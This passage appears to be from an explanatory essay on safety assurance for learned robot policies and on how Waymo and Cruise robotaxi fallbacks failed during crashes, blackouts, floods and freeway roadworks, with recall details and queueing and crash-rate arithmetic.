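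For the arm that unloads mugs, the top claim might be that version 12 of the policy, with a given gripper and a maximum speed, presents an acceptable risk to adults in a fenced-off canteen kitchen. The case then has to argue at least the following:

- The hazard list includes failures without any broken part, such as crushing a glass near someone's hand.
- The training data and tests cover the stated kitchen, and the robot detects when it has left those conditions.
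- The protective stop works whatever the policy commands, and doesn't rely on the same camera or power supply.
- The developer has tested the fallback from the states in which the robot will actually need it.
- Any change to the policy, gripper or kitchen triggers a review of the evidence it affects.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against adding up different kinds of evidence as if they were independent. A proof about braking, a thousand simulated runs and a month without accidents may all depend on the camera being correctly mounted. If it has slipped, all three become much weaker evidence. The month without accidents may also just mean that nobody came near the robot.

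European law will treat learned safety functions separately from learned task policies. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the old Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but they must involve a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) if a safety component or embedded system uses machine learning with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour" to ensure a safety function. This rule could cover a learned camera system that detects people and stops the arm, but a policy that only moves mugs, behind a conventional scanner and brake, would not fall under it just because it is learned.

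The regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, that people can correct the machine at all times, and that safety software records data on its decisions. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether a network that stops learning before the machine goes on sale counts as self-evolving. Manufacturers have a strong reason to avoid the question by keeping learned components out of their safety functions.

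### Readiness profiles, and the risk of paperwork

A buyer comparing robots may not want to read a full safety case for each one. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando, who works at Panasonic, proposes a readiness profile that scores a robot separately on task competence, technical reliability, the human work it needs, and assurance. The profile also sets a minimum for each of safety, security, governance, updates and awareness of the operating boundary. A robot below any of these minimums counts as not ready, however well it does elsewhere. A plain average would let a 99% success rate make up for having no tested way to undo a bad update.

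Ando also proposes a one-page deployment-evidence card for research papers. It would list the number of trials and interventions, set-up time, slowest response times, energy use, the safety monitor and the fallback. Researchers would have to write "not measured" for anything they did not measure. That would take almost no effort and would stop readers from assuming that a robot tested for an afternoon can run for a month.

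The objection is that a complete card looks authoritative even if its entries depend on ten runs or one engineer's opinion, and a supplier whose contract depends on passing a gate has an incentive to interpret the requirement loosely. Ando's card does include whether each result comes from recorded data, tests or expert judgement. But Ando acknowledges that nobody has shown on a large scale that these profiles predict what happens after deployment, and the proposal sets no universal thresholds.

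*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a scale from T0 (no substantiated trustworthiness) to T5 (trustworthiness sustained through controlled changes) as a basis for comparison, not certification. A single grade would be easier than a profile to advertise and to quote without its conditions.

Ando suggests testing the profiles by scoring robots at the start of many pilot projects, then checking whether those with better scores need fewer interventions per hour and stay in service longer. If they don't, the scores or their weights have to change. Without such results, a buyer learns more from the number of trials, hours and interventions behind each entry than from the score.

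## What happened when robotaxi fallbacks met blackouts, floods and roadworks?

Driverless taxis are the largest public test of fallback behaviour so far, and they operate among people who can't be fenced off from them. In the United States, a company that recalls its driving software must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) what went wrong and what it changed, so outsiders can often reconstruct what triggered a fallback, how it was supposed to work and why it failed.

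On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, as it was designed to do after a side impact. The pedestrian was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

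After a minor collision such as a scraped door, pulling over is a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, because another vehicle may hit a car stopped in a traffic lane. But pulling over is safe only if the software has correctly located everyone nearby, which is least likely just after a collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 30 to 300 million miles without such a collision to show, from driving alone, that the rate was lower than that. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

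In January 2026, a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo had a person direct the car's next movement. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. An agent can catch the kind of error that Cruise's software made if one is available and the cameras show where the victim is.

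### Setting off again too soon

Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian when it moved again after stopping. Waymo has also had trouble at least twice with cars moving again after a stop. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped for buses but sometimes set off while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo had updated every affected car by the time it filed the recall in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether that update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

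The other case involved a police officer directing traffic by hand on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when the officer told it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November.

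When a person orders a robotaxi to stop, the order still applies if a lorry then blocks the car's view of that person. Developers therefore have to test the conditions under which the car may move off as thoroughly as those that make it stop.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes also requests confirmation of its decision from a remote assistance agent before crossing.

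Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Some cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later.

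The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the basic rule works, but Waymo does not say how many attempts ended in a stalled car, so the success rate is unknown. If one attempt in a hundred did, about 70 cars stalled, enough to block many streets.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and it says they worked well in smaller outages. Its fix was to send the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

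### A queue that locks up

A cautious rule can bring a fleet to a standstill, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 300 cars share two agents, and each request takes 30 seconds, so the agents can answer 240 requests an hour. If each car requests help once every two hours on an ordinary day, the agents receive 150 requests an hour and can keep up.

In a blackout, each car meets 20 dark signals per hour of driving and asks for confirmation at one in ten of them. With its ordinary requests, it now asks 2.5 times an hour. If all 300 cars kept moving, they would send 750 requests an hour, about three times as many as the agents can answer. Waiting cars send no new requests, however, so the queue stops growing once the cars still driving send only as many as the agents can handle:

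cars still driving = 240 / 2.5 = 96

The other 204 cars are stopped in the road, each waiting about 51 minutes for an answer. Nothing has broken, and every car is following a rule that would be harmless if that car were alone on the street. A pilot with 30 cars would never reveal the problem, because a single agent could handle all 75 of its requests per hour.

The operator could put at least seven agents on duty instead of two. Alternatively, it could have the cars request a check at only one dark signal in a hundred, which would cut the total to 210 requests an hour, few enough for two agents. Waymo's repair resembles this second option. But in each hour of the blackout, 540 crossings that a person would have checked would go unchecked. If one in a thousand of those went wrong, the fleet would make a mistake about every two hours, which is acceptable for clumsy turns but not for collisions.

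The real queue was probably harder to clear than this one because some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, according to an essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An agent who answers a boxed-in car can't get it moving until someone moves the car in front, and a system that treats every car as independent may not identify which one to free first.

Waymo's cars disrupted traffic in San Francisco again during the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Fireworks are scheduled, unlike a substation fire, so an operator can keep its cars out of the area or bring in more agents beforehand.

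### How much help is available?

Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't give the number of agents on duty or the length of the delays. Without both figures, readers can't judge whether fewer requests will be enough next time.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure there is backup for a catastrophic failure. She and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, both want operators to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman's main worry is an earthquake, which would be harder to handle than the blackout because it could bring down the mobile network as well as the traffic lights. Adding more remote agents wouldn't help if they couldn't reach the cars, so the cars would need a way to clear the road by themselves.

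Tesla's robotaxis in San Francisco had human drivers at the wheel, who could deal with a dark signal without asking anyone. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the blackout had not affected the robotaxis, but that doesn't show how they would have coped without drivers. Tesla's record without drivers is much shorter. NHTSA opened an investigation into its Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

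### Driving into water, then stopping in it

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) identifies this as a general defect in Waymo's cars, which might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop. Slowing is reasonable for a puddle, but a car can lose control in deep water even at a reduced speed.

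Waymo narrowed its operating domain the same day, using weather-based controls and map changes to avoid times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Waymo later had to pause its service in Atlanta after another car drove into a flooded street despite these restrictions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

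During heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November, several Waymo cars blocked intersections instead of driving through the water. One stood in a flooded crosswalk while traffic went around it, and another stopped in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. Waymo then paused service across the city until the weather improved.

A car that can detect water but can't judge its depth well would be expected to make both mistakes. Making it more cautious would prevent some dangerous crossings but block more roads. Better depth estimates would reduce both problems, as would stopping earlier, where the car can still turn round. Operators can also use rain forecasts to withdraw their fleets before the first car gets stuck.

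### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo launched its freeway service in 2025. The table lists the entries into closed lanes described in its two freeway recalls of 2026.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information on closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, updated the software, recalled 3,871 vehicles |
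| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Made a change to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Suspended freeway rides everywhere, recalled 4,488 vehicles |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains the spring events. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs that closed the ramps and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones from the neighbouring lane. In some cases the software had not recognised the work zone, and in others it had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If a lorry drifts towards the car, for example, an empty lane behind a row of cones can look like the safest place to go, even though people may be working there on foot.

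A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up past construction signs in May while police chased it. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

The June update improved how well cars recognised work zones and gave those zones priority over other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo gave its remote agents more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. Waymo says it first returned to freeways on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as beginning on 29 July.

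The entries started again in October. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car met a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Most drivers understand that they should stay behind the police, but the Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

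Also on 6 November, Waymo made a change intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (second recall, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Narrowing the operating domain in this way works only if the operator knows where the closures are. When a road crew starts early or police close a lane after a crash, the car has to recognise the cones by itself, and it was unclear whether Waymo's cars could do that.

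These failures were also strongly correlated. If the eight autumn entries include the three cars near Burlingame, 18 of the year's 24 entries happened on four days. The two periods in the table averaged about one entry every three days. At that rate, if the entries were independent, a day with seven would come about once in 40,000 years. Cars with the same software that meet the same cones tend to make the same mistake. The operator can limit the damage if it notices the first failure in time to close that stretch of road to the whole fleet.

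California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*) but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall of 4,488 vehicles. By 30 November, it still had no permanent remedy, and its cars remained off the freeways.

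It is hard to tell how much the June repair helped. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. The rate per mile may have fallen if the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, but the spring filing doesn't include mileage. The DMV noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, and it will keep the ban until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles.

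Ordinary driving would take a long time to provide that evidence. Suppose Waymo wants to show with 95% confidence that a new version enters closed lanes less than once in 36 days of driving by the whole fleet, which is a tenth of the autumn rate. It would need about 109 days of whole-fleet driving without an entry. Test cars covering a tenth of the fleet's usual freeway miles would take three years to do that, and longer if failures come in clusters. Waymo will therefore have to rely largely on staged closures, simulation and replays of the known cases, and argue in something like a safety case that they represent real roadworks.

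### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company calculates its own crash rate per mile driven and estimates the human rate from police reports and traffic data for the areas where it operates. For less serious injuries, it raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes.

The main result probably holds, although critics can reasonably question that allowance, the choice of roads and the fact that the company makes the comparison itself. If the estimated human rate were 30% higher than the true one, the reduction in serious crashes would still be 93.5%. The estimate would have to be 20 times the true rate for there to be no reduction.

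The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, though the analysis does not support the 95% figure. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but only because the company put more cars on the road.

Deaths are much harder to assess. RAND calculated that doing so would take 275 million miles without a death, whereas Waymo reported more than 100 million driverless miles in December 2025.

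A robotaxi fleet can have a low crash rate and still handle rare events badly, because nearly all its miles are ordinary driving. None of the autumn's closed-lane entries caused a collision, so they add nothing to the crash rate, and neither does a car that blocks a fire engine during a blackout. Even a disaster might hardly change the rate. Suppose Waymo's cars have had five serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. If several cars then drove into a road crew and caused three more, Waymo could still report 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

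The two problems also grow differently as the fleet expands. Twice as many cars on similar roads will have roughly twice as many ordinary crashes, at the same rate per mile. In the queue example, 96 cars keep driving however large the fleet is, unless the operator adds agents. Doubling the fleet from 300 to 600 would therefore raise the number standing in the road from 204 to 504. A city that licenses robotaxis needs to know how many could block its streets in the worst hour of the year, as well as how often they crash.
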